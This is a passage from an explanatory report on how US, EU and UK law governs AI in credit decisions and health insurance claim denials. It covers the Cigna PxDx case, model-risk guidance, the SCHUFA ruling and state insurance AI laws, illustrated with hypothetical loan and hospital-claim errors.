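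Patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise that a medical director would decide, because doctors used the system to issue the denials. On 31 March 2025, the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* rejected that reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Judge Dale Drozd also cited the alleged 1.2 seconds as a reason to doubt that doctors could oversee the system.

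Drozd dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits and found that PxDx had not reviewed the bills of three of the six plaintiffs. The other three could go ahead with their claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to run the plan in its members' interests). At that stage a court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so Drozd did not decide what Cigna's doctors had done.

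The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) removed one of the three named plaintiffs on 12 August. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, both sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their arguments for a class action by 29 October 2026 and their final reply by 15 March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. By August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a parallel class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut.

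### Who appeals, and who wins

Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which a patient can hardly document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

Few patients appeal. ProPublica found a document in which Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Plaintiffs in one suit say about 0.2% of policyholders appeal denied claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. Mello and colleagues blame the low numbers partly on letters that patients find hard to understand.

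Appeals often succeed. Mello and colleagues cite KFF's analysis of 2023 Medicare Advantage data, which found that nearly 82% of appealed denials were fully or partly overturned. Patients and doctors appealed only a little over a tenth of denials. These figures cover requests for advance approval, and the figures for bills for care already given can be quite different. In the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, KFF found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023 and that insurers upheld 56% of the denials that were appealed.

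The 82% overturn rate for appealed denials is not a reliable estimate of how many Medicare Advantage denials were wrong overall, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, a lot of money at stake or a doctor willing to help. Some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time, so the original denial may have been reasonable given the evidence the insurer had. The van Terheyden case shows that insurers also uphold some denials that are wrong.

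If patients appeal 115 of 1,000 denials and win 92, the other 885 denials remain unexamined. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9.2%, if all 885 were correct, to 97.7%, if none were. Only reviewing a random sample of denials, including uncontested ones, would narrow that range.

Refused borrowers have less recourse. The bus driver can ask the lender to reconsider, but no independent reviewer is available to recheck the pay stub the way an outside doctor rechecked van Terheyden's blood test.

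### How many errors get through both checks

The following calculation combines sign-off and appeal. All the rates are illustrative, and no insurer has published the ones that matter most.

| Step | Illustrative rate | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| The model summarises hospital records | | 100,000 |
| The summary has a material omission | 2% | 2,000 |
| The reviewer misses it | 40% | 800 |
| The omission causes a wrong denial | 30% | 240 |
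| The patient or hospital appeals | 11.5% | about 28 |
| The appeal succeeds | 80% | about 22 |

Reviewers catch 1,200 of the 2,000 omissions, which is a substantial benefit. Appeals then correct about 22 of the 240 wrong denials and leave about 218. As a formula, with N summaries, the number of wrong denials that remain is:

N × m × (1 − c) × d × (1 − a × s)

Here m is the rate of material omissions, c the share that reviewers catch, d the share of missed omissions that cause a wrong denial, a the share of wrong denials that someone appeals, and s the share of appeals that succeed.

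Improving the review would reduce wrong denials far more than encouraging appeals would. About 109 wrong denials would remain if reviewers caught 80% of omissions instead of 60%, compared with about 196 if the appeal rate doubled to 23%. At an appeal rate of 1%, which is closer to the marketplace figure, appeals would correct only about two of the 240 wrong denials.

The formula treats the rates as independent, which they probably aren't. Reviewers are likely to catch the most obvious omissions, so the ones they miss may also be harder to spot on appeal. If the doctor who hears the appeal reads the same summary, the appeal's chance of success could be well below 80%.

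A lower omission rate can make reviewers complacent, so they catch a smaller share of the omissions that remain. Suppose the insurer adopts a better model that cuts the rate of material omissions from 2% to 1%, leaving 1,000, and reviewers come to trust it so much that they catch only 20% of them. They then miss 800, the same number as before, and the insurer still issues 240 wrong denials.

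## Rules for AI in lending in the United States, the European Union and Britain

Software entered the bus driver's $5,000 income as $4,000, and a fixed rule then refused the loan. If the lender is a large US bank, federal guidance on testing models covers almost none of the steps that went wrong. US laws on discrimination and on reasons for refusal cover the whole decision, whatever technology the bank used. The European Union regulates the scoring system as well as the decision, but its most detailed rules do not start until December 2027. Britain relies mainly on general rules that cover everything a lender does, including its use of AI.

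### What the US model-risk guidance covers

On 17 April 2026 three federal agencies replaced the guidance on model risk management that US banks had used since 2011. The agencies were the Federal Reserve; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which bankers know by its letter number, SR 26-2, contains the shared text.

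The agencies define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that turns data into numerical estimates on the basis of statistical, economic or financial theory. They exclude simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of machine learning remain covered. Applied to the driver's file, the definition works out like this:

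| Step in the file | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the pay stub | No | Generative AI |
| Software divides debt payments by income | No | Simple arithmetic |
| A scoring model estimates the probability of default | Yes | A statistical estimate |
| A rule refuses any ratio above 43% | Probably not | A fixed rule |
| A language model summarises a borderline file for an underwriter | No | Generative AI |

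The scoring model is the only step clearly covered by the guidance. Even with the wrong income, it put the driver's default probability at 9.5%, which was low enough to pass. The refusal came from the misreading, the division and the rule, so the bank could validate its scoring model perfectly and still refuse the driver.

The boundary is not absolute, because the agencies count the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk and suggest that testers assess those inputs critically. A conscientious validator would therefore ask where the income figure came from, and might compare a sample of figures with the original pay stubs. For the pay-stub reader itself, the agencies say only that the bank's risk management should determine the controls.

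For covered models, the agencies recommend validation before first use, monitoring afterwards, and "effective challenge" by experts independent enough to criticise a model and senior enough to get it changed. They also recommend comparing a model's outputs with what later happened, but in lending that comparison leaves out refused applicants. The agencies define model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, such as financial loss and errors in financial statements. Turning away a good customer costs the bank only a little profit, so a bank that follows the guidance closely may still have little reason to look for cases like the driver's.

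One practical argument for excluding generative AI is that guidance written around today's agents could soon be out of date. Another is that much of the validation routine is designed for a model that produces a number and stays the same between checks. Even without the footnote, the definition would leave out much of what language models do in lending, since a credit memo is not a quantitative estimate. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the definition is narrower than the 2011 one.

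But the agencies have left banks to work out the alternative. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argues that the work now falls to every existing department, from procurement to internal audit. It suggests testing whether a bank could name the one person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes without making a phone call first.

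### Who has to follow it

Strictly, no bank has to follow the agencies' guidance, which states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies can still act against a bank if poor model management leads it to break the law or operate unsafely, but the examiner has to show the violation or unsafe practice, and a missing validation report is not enough by itself.

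The agencies also expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. ConnectOne Bank and First Internet Bank, which both use agents in business lending, are well below that size. The guidance can still apply to a smaller bank if it relies heavily on complex models or does business outside ordinary community banking.

The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew *Credit Scoring Models: Examination Guidance* (1997) on the same day, along with its appendix on safety and compliance issues in credit scoring. The general guidance still covers scoring models, but national bank examiners no longer have this document devoted to them. The OCC (2026) presented the changes as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) points out that banks and their suppliers had relied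 heavily on the old guidance, so practice may change more slowly than the documents.

The agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. A request for information only invites comments, so any new guidance would come later. DefenseStorm (2026), which sells security services to banks, reported that the agencies had not issued the request by mid-June. It is unclear whether they have issued it since.

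### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title is misleading because the agency, following a September 2026 executive order, uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, including tools that read pay stubs. The OCC says it prepared the document with the help of such technology and that a human reviewed and approved it.

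The framework lists credit decisions among the uses that examiners may look at. The OCC says the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the rest. The framework has sixteen components grouped into six "pillars". The last column of the table applies each pillar to the driver's file.

| Pillar | What it concerns | A question about the pay-stub reader |
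|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may take | May it only extract figures, or also reject a document? |
| Risk | The consequences of a bad output | Can a wrong income cause an automatic refusal? |
| Control | Ways to prevent unsafe or unauthorised actions | Does anything compare gross pay with net pay and deductions? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Which manager receives the error rate? |
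| Resilience | Detecting, containing and repairing failures | Could the bank find and reopen every affected file? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | Has anyone tested it on pay stubs with known answers? |

These questions would address the driver's problem much more directly than SR 26-2 does, and an examiner who asked the question about automatic refusals would be close to finding it.

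The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC suggests basing the tier less on technical sophistication than on the possible consequences, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it. A simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafting. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) also lists as relevant factors whether the bank can reverse the decision, how the decision affects customers and how well anyone can explain it.

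This ranking is sensible and would put a crude pay-stub reader that feeds an automatic refusal above a more capable chatbot that answers staff questions. The drafting example calls for some caution, though, because a credit memo is also an internal draft and can sway a loan decision. A bank that put all drafting tools in the lowest tier would rank them by what they are allowed to do and ignore how much the loan officer relies on them.

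The OCC calls human approval in advance "human in the loop" and human monitoring "human on the loop". It suggests that banks choose the arrangement based on the consequences, the volume of cases and how easily they could undo a mistake. It doesn't set a minimum review time per case or a share of errors that reviewers should catch.

According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC says its framework for bank examiners creates no supervisory expectations for banks, and it does not expect banks to use the document to assess themselves. Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and a bank need not define a separate risk appetite for it. Most of the suggestions are phrased as things a bank "may" or "could" do.

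The practical effect of the OCC's AI guidance for examiners is debatable. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, reports for Reuters that banks typically follow such guidance closely although it is not legally binding. They have good reason to, since they can see from the document what an examiner might ask. But a bank that disagrees with an examiner can point to the OCC's statement that the framework contains no enforceable standards. The guidance will probably work best as a checklist for banks that already want to test their systems.

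### The other supervisors

Neither the Federal Reserve nor the FDIC appears to have published an equivalent framework. Both issued the April guidance, with its exclusion, and the Federal Reserve has joined the OCC in asking banks about AI in lending during examinations. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and FDIC narrowed what examiners look for, telling them to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). A bank that wrongly refuses a few hundred good borrowers loses little money, so bank examiners could now give such errors a lower priority, even if the refusals raise questions under consumer law.

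Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, thinks the lack of new rules is manageable, and argues that examiners already have tools for making sure these systems operate safely (Harker 2026, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*). State attorneys general are less satisfied and want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance (Pape 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

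In September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group for state bank regulators, published a guide with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The guide extends to generative AI (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026), though most of the largest banks have national charters. State-chartered banks also have a federal supervisor, so a bank could face questions about a language model from its state examiner even though federal model-risk guidance excludes that model.

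State regulation matters even more for lenders that are not banks. SR 26-2 and the OCC's framework do not apply to independent mortgage companies or online lenders, yet non-banks make more than half of US home-purchase loans. States license and examine these lenders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can supervise non-bank mortgage lenders, payday lenders, private student lenders and some larger companies in other markets, and the Federal Trade Commission can sue non-bank lenders that break credit law. By November, state regulators were moving AI into routine supervision of banks and non-banks, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

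Many smaller companies may have little to show examiners. National Mortgage Professional's *Conference of State Bank Supervisors*, a page of news items about the group, mentions a survey in which 40% of smaller mortgage lenders reported continuous monitoring of their AI, compared with 80% of larger ones. Monitoring can mean many things, so even lenders that report it may not check for the kind of error that affected the driver.

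Credit unions have a separate federal regulator, the National Credit Union Administration. In its plan for 2026 to 2030, the agency aims to help credit unions adopt new technology responsibly, according to Tandem's *What Are the Regulators Saying About Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

### The credit law that applies to any technology

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance or has exercised certain consumer rights. It covers both business and personal loans, from banks and non-banks. The CFPB's Regulation B sets out the details.

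A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Very small businesses get much the same treatment as consumers, while a company with revenue above $1 million may have to ask for the reasons in writing. The rules make no exception for models that are too complex to explain, so a lender can't send a lawful notice if it can't find out why its system refused someone.

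The CFPB said as much in two circulars, one on complex algorithms in 2022 and one on its sample forms in 2023. In the second, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a standard list if that reason did not reflect what the model had used. The bureau has since moved away from this sort of document, and it withdrew 67 pieces of guidance in May 2025. But the circulars only interpreted duties in the Act and Regulation B, so a lender that gets its reasons for refusal wrong in the ways described earlier, for instance by letting a language model invent them, would still be breaking the law.

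The Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies if the refusal is based even partly on a credit report. The lender must name the bureau that supplied the report and tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy and to dispute mistakes. The driver can use a dispute to remove a stranger's debt from the credit record, but not to correct the misread pay stub, because that error arose in the lender's software and no bureau has a record of it.

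A lender cannot pass these duties to a vendor. In 2023 the three banking agencies told banks that using an outside company does not reduce their responsibility to comply with the law. SR 26-2 recommends that banks validate models they buy, but accepts that a vendor may refuse to hand over its code or data. The bank can then test the product only by giving it cases and examining the answers. A vendor may also be liable. Regulation B treats any company that regularly takes part in credit decisions as a creditor. That could include a vendor whose software in effect makes the decisions, though a vendor that only supplies a tool can reasonably argue that it takes no part in them.

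### The retreat from disparate impact

For decades, US regulators read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as also prohibiting disparate impact. For example, a scoring model might count time at the current address, and one ethnic group might move more often. Regulators could challenge the model if the variable lowered that group's approvals and the lender either had no sufficient business reason for using it or could have used a less harmful alternative.

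In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to drop disparate-impact liability as far as the law allowed, and the OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact that summer. The CFPB proposed removing the doctrine from Regulation B in November 2025 and finalised the change in April 2026, effective that July. Under the new rule, a lender that uses a neutral variable breaks the Equal Credit Opportunity Act only if it deliberately uses the variable as a stand-in for a protected characteristic.

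Supporters of the change argue that the Act prohibits discrimination against an applicant but never mentions effects, and that fear of statistical disparities pushes lenders towards informal quotas. Opponents answer that intent is a poor test for a model with hundreds of variables, because the harm may come from a combination that nobody chose. The Supreme Court has not decided which reading is right, and courts no longer have to defer to an agency's view, so applicants can still argue in their own lawsuits that the Act covers effects.

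Housing loans are treated differently because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and no agency can overturn that ruling. The Act applies to loans for repairing a home as well as for buying one, so it would cover the driver's $12,000 loan for a new roof but not the bakery's loan for an oven. States can also enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did in its 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest.

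The end of the disparate-impact rule affects some of the tests described earlier more than others. If a model refuses an application under one name and approves the same application under another, it is treating people differently, which remains illegal under any reading. Under the long-standing official commentary on Regulation B, such treatment is illegal even without conscious intent to discriminate. It is not settled how a court would apply that to a language model, which has no intent in the ordinary sense. A lender that stops all testing because the rule has gone would be taking a risk, since a counterfactual audit is one of the few ways to find unintended unequal treatment.

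### Colorado's law

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI in important decisions, including lending. The law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to carry out impact assessments. After strong opposition from industry, the state delayed the law from February to June 2026 and then repealed it before it took effect.

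The replacement became law on 14 May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the Mortgage Bankers Association's *State Artificial Intelligence Law and the Real Estate Finance Industry* records. It focuses on notices. People affected by automated decisions should learn that a company used the technology and receive an explanation of an unfavourable result, with a chance to correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The new law drops the general duty of care, so it puts less pressure on a lender to look for discrimination before anyone complains. It might be more useful to the bus driver than the old law, because the right to correct wrong data would cover a misread pay stub.

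The Mortgage Bankers Association opposes a patchwork of state laws. It points out that mortgage lenders depend on tools developed or required by federal bodies, including the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and wants states to leave those systems to federal regulators. This is a fair point about software that a lender can't alter, but it has less force for a pay-stub reading tool that the lender chose and configured itself.

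Texas has a narrower AI law, in force since January 2026, that forbids using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the law, a disparate impact is not enough to prove that intent.

### The EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including systems meant to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect fraud. This category does not cover lending to companies, so a model that scores the bakery would fall outside it if the bakery is a company. If the owner trades under their own name, it is less clear whether the category applies.

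The list also includes health insurance, but only for assessing risk and setting prices. An insurer's model that calculates the teacher's premium would be high-risk, but one that summarises her hospital record to decide whether to pay a claim generally would not. Another entry covers systems that public authorities, or organisations acting for them, use to grant or withdraw public benefits and services, including healthcare. Some claims systems in public health insurance could therefore be high-risk.

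The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed on a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that moved the date for these uses to 2 December 2027. A system already in use on that date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A lender could therefore introduce a scoring model in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting most of the requirements, as long as it didn't significantly change the design.

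After that date, the developer of a high-risk credit system must manage its risks, check its training data for errors and bias, document the system, record its operation and design it so that people can oversee it. A bank that builds its own model counts as the developer. Before first using the system, the lender must assess its effect on applicants' fundamental rights. The lender must also tell applicants about the system and assign competent staff to oversee it. A refused applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

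The EU AI Act's requirement for an "appropriate" level of accuracy is the closest that any of the three jurisdictions comes to a standard for how AI must behave in lending. But the Act does not say what level is appropriate, so two lenders could set quite different error limits and both argue that they comply.

The Act also might not cover the step that caused the driver's refusal. It exempts some systems that only carry out a narrow procedural task or prepare for an assessment, and its preamble gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. Reading the income off a pay stub closely fits that example. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so the outcome depends largely on whether regulators treat the pay-stub reader as a separate tool or as part of the credit-scoring system. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk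 systems on 19 May 2026.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers the simplest scoring models. Guidelines that the Commission issued in February 2025 place some established uses of linear and logistic regression outside the Act's definition of AI. A lender might argue that this excludes a scorecard like the three-variable formula in the driver's case, though the argument would be much harder to make for boosted trees. The result would be odd, since a lender using a miscalibrated formula can refuse as many good borrowers as one using miscalibrated trees.

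### Scores as decisions: the SCHUFA case

European borrowers already have rights under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and two court judgments have strengthened those rights. The GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, and it must usually let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result.

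In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, whose score had led a lender to refuse someone a loan. The court rejected the argument lenders and bureaus had previously relied on, that the bureau only supplied a score and the lender's staff made the decision.

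The court treated the credit score as the decision so that the bureau, which knows how the score was calculated, would have to explain it. If only the lender's final step counted as the decision, the bureau could tell an applicant that it had decided nothing, and the lender could say that it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

The judgment makes human sign-off a weaker defence in Europe. If a loan officer approves or refuses whatever the score suggests, the decision still counts as automated. The court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score before the rule applies, and the rule may not cover a score that is one of several real considerations. The case did not involve a language model, but the court's reasoning could extend to a model's written recommendation if officers accept it in nearly every case. A lender could gauge its exposure by counting how often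 its officers disagree with the score or recommendation.

### What an explanation must contain: Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In February 2025 the court ruled on what such an explanation must include. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result.

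The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had used the personal data to reach that result. Sending a complicated formula would not be enough. It could be acceptable to explain how far a change in the data would have altered the outcome. If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

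Suppose a European lender treated the bus driver in the same way. Its rule is to refuse applicants with a debt-to-income ratio above 43%, so monthly debt payments of $1,900 require an income of at least 1,900 / 0.43, or about $4,420. The kind of explanation the court described could tell the driver that the loan would have passed this rule with an income of $4,420 a month. The driver earns $5,000, so would see that something was wrong. The US notice gives only the debt-to-income ratio as the reason, which would not alert the driver to the error. The GDPR also entitles people to get a copy of their data and have errors corrected, but they have to ask, and many refused applicants never will.

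A newer EU directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, adds rights specific to lending. If a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for human intervention, an explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision. Someone must then look at the file again, but that person works for the lender, so the protection is weaker than review by an outsider, such as the doctor who eventually overruled Cigna on the vitamin D test.

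### Britain

Britain has no AI Act and no separate AI rules for lenders. Its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies on existing requirements, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and rules that make named senior managers responsible for parts of the business. The Equality Act 2010 covers indirect discrimination, the British equivalent of disparate impact, so lenders must be able to justify using a neutral variable that disadvantages a protected group.

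Banks that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital also have to consider the Bank of England's principles on model risk, in effect since May 2024. These define a model more broadly than SR 26-2 does, because they include qualitative as well as quantitative output. A credit memo written by a language model could therefore count as model output in Britain, although US agencies have explicitly excluded the same software. The principles don't formally apply to most smaller banks or to non-bank lenders.

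British lenders, unlike American ones, have no general duty to list the main reasons for every refusal, though a lender that refuses a loan because of a credit bureau's data must identify the bureau. Britain's rules on automated decisions have also moved away from the EU's. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed companies to make most significant decisions without human involvement as long as they tell the person, let them challenge the decision and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

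The new Act applies these safeguards to decisions made without "meaningful" human involvement. To judge whether involvement was meaningful, a company must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The SCHUFA judgment, which came after Britain left the EU, does not bind British courts, but this test could lead them to a similar result when a loan officer merely accepts the score.

The FCA has been considering whether these general rules will be enough. In January 2026 it asked Sheldon Mills, who had led its work on consumers and competition, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. His remit included the systems firms use, AI agents that act for customers, and how regulation might need to adapt to both. The Mills Review appeared in July 2026. It advises the regulator, so it did not change lenders' obligations when they use software to read pay stubs.

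In the same month that the FCA set up the review, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. The committee wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on what senior managers must understand about the systems they are responsible for.

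## Rules for AI in health insurance claims

The teacher's insurer refused to pay for her three nights in hospital because an AI summary left out the tablets that hadn't worked. Her type of coverage mainly determines whether a clinician had to make that decision and whether an official may inspect the software. She might not know which type she has, because large insurers sell their own policies, process claims for employers and run Medicare and Medicaid plans, and her card could carry the same company's name in every case.

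### One hospital stay under four kinds of coverage

| Coverage | Main supervisor | Who must make the denial | Who may inspect the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-regulated plan | State insurance regulator | In many states, a licensed clinician | The regulator, under express powers in some states |
| Self-funded employer plan | US Department of Labor | Nobody in particular, though an appeal must involve a health professional | The department can investigate the plan, but has no specific power over AI |
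| Medicare Advantage | Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) | A health professional must review it | CMS can audit the plan, but has no specific power over AI |
| Medicaid managed care | State Medicaid agency, under federal rules | "An individual" with suitable expertise | Depends largely on the state's contract with the plan |

A state regulates the teacher's health plan if she or her employer buys it from an insurer. In California, for instance, only a doctor or another competent health professional may decide that her hospital stay was not medically necessary, and state regulators may inspect the software the insurer used.

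In a self-funded plan, the employer pays the claims itself and usually hires an insurer to process them. Most workers with employer coverage are in such plans, according to KFF. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) generally exempts private employers' self-funded plans from state insurance law, so state rules on AI probably don't protect these workers. ERISA does require a "full and fair" review of claims, but the Department of Labor has not explained what that means when software does part of the work. If the teacher appeals a denial that involved medical judgement, the plan must consult a health professional who had no part in the original decision. She can then ask for a review by someone independent of the plan.

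The department can act against automated denials even without a rule on AI. KFF describes a case in which the department accused a large claims administrator of refusing claims in bulk without assessing each one. The settlement created a fund to compensate patients. ERISA also requires employers to monitor their vendors and act in enrollees' interests, but enrollees have not yet won a case against an employer for failing to do so with a health plan.

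ERISA doesn't cover government employers. If the teacher works at a public school, her protection depends on whether her state extends its insurance rules to public employees' plans, as Washington does with its AI law.

Medicare Advantage plans mostly cover people over 65, though the teacher could qualify earlier through a disability. CMS forbids these plans from deciding medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. The plans must also follow Medicare's admission rule, under which a stay generally qualifies if the doctor reasonably expected it to last past two midnights. That would help the teacher, who stayed for three nights, but a reviewer who didn't know about the tablets might still think her doctor's expectation was unreasonable. Federal law overrides almost all state rules for these plans, including rules on AI. In 2024 the Biden administration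 proposed further rules on bias in the plans' AI, but the Trump administration did not finalise them.

The federal rule for Medicaid managed care, in which private companies run coverage for people on low incomes, requires "an individual" to make any denial. Regulators did not write it with AI in mind. It seems to rule out a fully automatic denial but does not specify what the individual must read. States can add requirements through their contracts with the companies, such as disclosing their use of AI.

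Some state laws leave out Medicaid, at least for now. California's law applies to Medicaid plans only if the state obtains any necessary federal approval and doesn't put federal funding at risk. Washington's legislators omitted Medicaid plans but wrote in the law that low-income patients deserve the same protection and that the legislature intends to add the plans as soon as feasible.

### What the state laws require

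More than a dozen states now have laws on AI in coverage decisions, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists laws in Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. It omits an Indiana law that took effect on 1 July. Two of the listed laws came after KFF's count at the end of April. Colorado's governor signed its law on 2 June, according to the law firm Snell & Wilmer, and Illinois enacted its law on 10 July.

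The most common requirement is that a clinician make the decision. In Illinois, only a "clinical peer" may refuse care as medically unnecessary. From January 2027, anyone in Utah who refuses advance approval on medical grounds must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. Georgia's law, which starts the same day, expressly allows AI to be used in decisions. But the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) explains that a person must carry out a review, with a clinical peer taking part, before the AI can issue a denial.

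Several states also require insurers to consider the individual patient. In Alabama and Colorado, insurers must base AI-assisted decisions on the patient's own clinical history, not only on data about groups. This would stop an insurer from refusing the teacher's third night merely because most patients with cellulitis go home after two. It would help less with the refusal she actually received, because the insurer's model used her own record but left out one fact.

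Disclosure rules vary by state. Utah will require insurers to tell the state, doctors and patients when they use AI to review requests. In Washington, a denial notice must give the credentials and specialty of the clinician who oversaw the decision, and large insurers must report each year the percentage of their denials "aided by" AI. The first reports were due on 1 October 2026. *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) requires the insurance commissioner to publish trends in requests, approvals and denials, but doesn't expressly require publication of the AI percentage. Georgia and Iowa have no AI-specific disclosure rules.

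California, Colorado and Washington require periodic reviews of an AI tool's accuracy. The California and Washington laws set neither a minimum accuracy nor a way to measure it. An insurer might therefore measure how often its nurses agree with the software, and that rate would be high if the nurses accepted the software's results without opening the records.

States' inspection powers also differ. In Texas, the insurance commissioner may inspect an insurer's use of automated decision systems at any time. California allows inspection of the tool itself, while Washington allows inspection of the insurer's policies and procedures for using AI. An auditor in Washington could find no fault with an insurer's policies without comparing any summaries with hospital records.

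### Whether the laws cover summaries and administrative denials

Most of these laws target software that refuses care, but the software in the teacher's case summarised her record for a person. Her insurer also received the bill after treatment, when some of the laws no longer apply. The table shows how six of them apply to her case and to administrative denials, which involve no medical judgement. The last two laws concern "downcoding", in which an insurer changes a billing code to a lower-paying one.

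| Law | Care already given | A summary that a person reads | Administrative denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Covered | Probably covered, as a tool used in the review | Not covered |
| Texas SB 815 | Covered | Probably not covered unless it suggests a decision | Not covered |
| Washington SB 5395 | Not covered | Allowed, but may count as AI aid in the yearly report | Not covered |
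| Utah SB 319 | Not covered | Allowed if the reviewer doesn't rely solely on it | Not covered |
| Indiana HB 1271 | Downcoding only | Not enough without the medical record | Not covered |
| Illinois SB 3114 | Downcoding only | A person must also consider the information on the claim | Downcoding only |

A broader early draft, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, would have barred insurers from using an automated system to suggest a denial or help make one. The version that passed bars such a system only from making a denial "wholly or partly", and it allows AI for administrative support. An insurer could argue that a summary is administrative support and that the nurse made the whole decision. The argument is weaker if the summary comes with a recommendation to deny the claim, because the law defines automated decision systems to include software that suggests or recommends conclusions.

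California's law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" used for utilization review on grounds of medical necessity, according to the copy in AGORA's database of AI legislation, *California SB 1120* (2024). That wording is broad enough to include tools that summarize claims and simple code-matching software like Cigna's PxDx. The California Department of Insurance's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), calls all these products "decision support tools", which also suggests that the department does not limit the law to software that makes decisions.

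The insurer must ensure that its tool does not "directly or indirectly cause harm" to the patient. Read literally, this would make the insurer responsible for the missing tablets. A court may well read it more narrowly, since almost any tool used on enough claims will eventually contribute to a harmful mistake.

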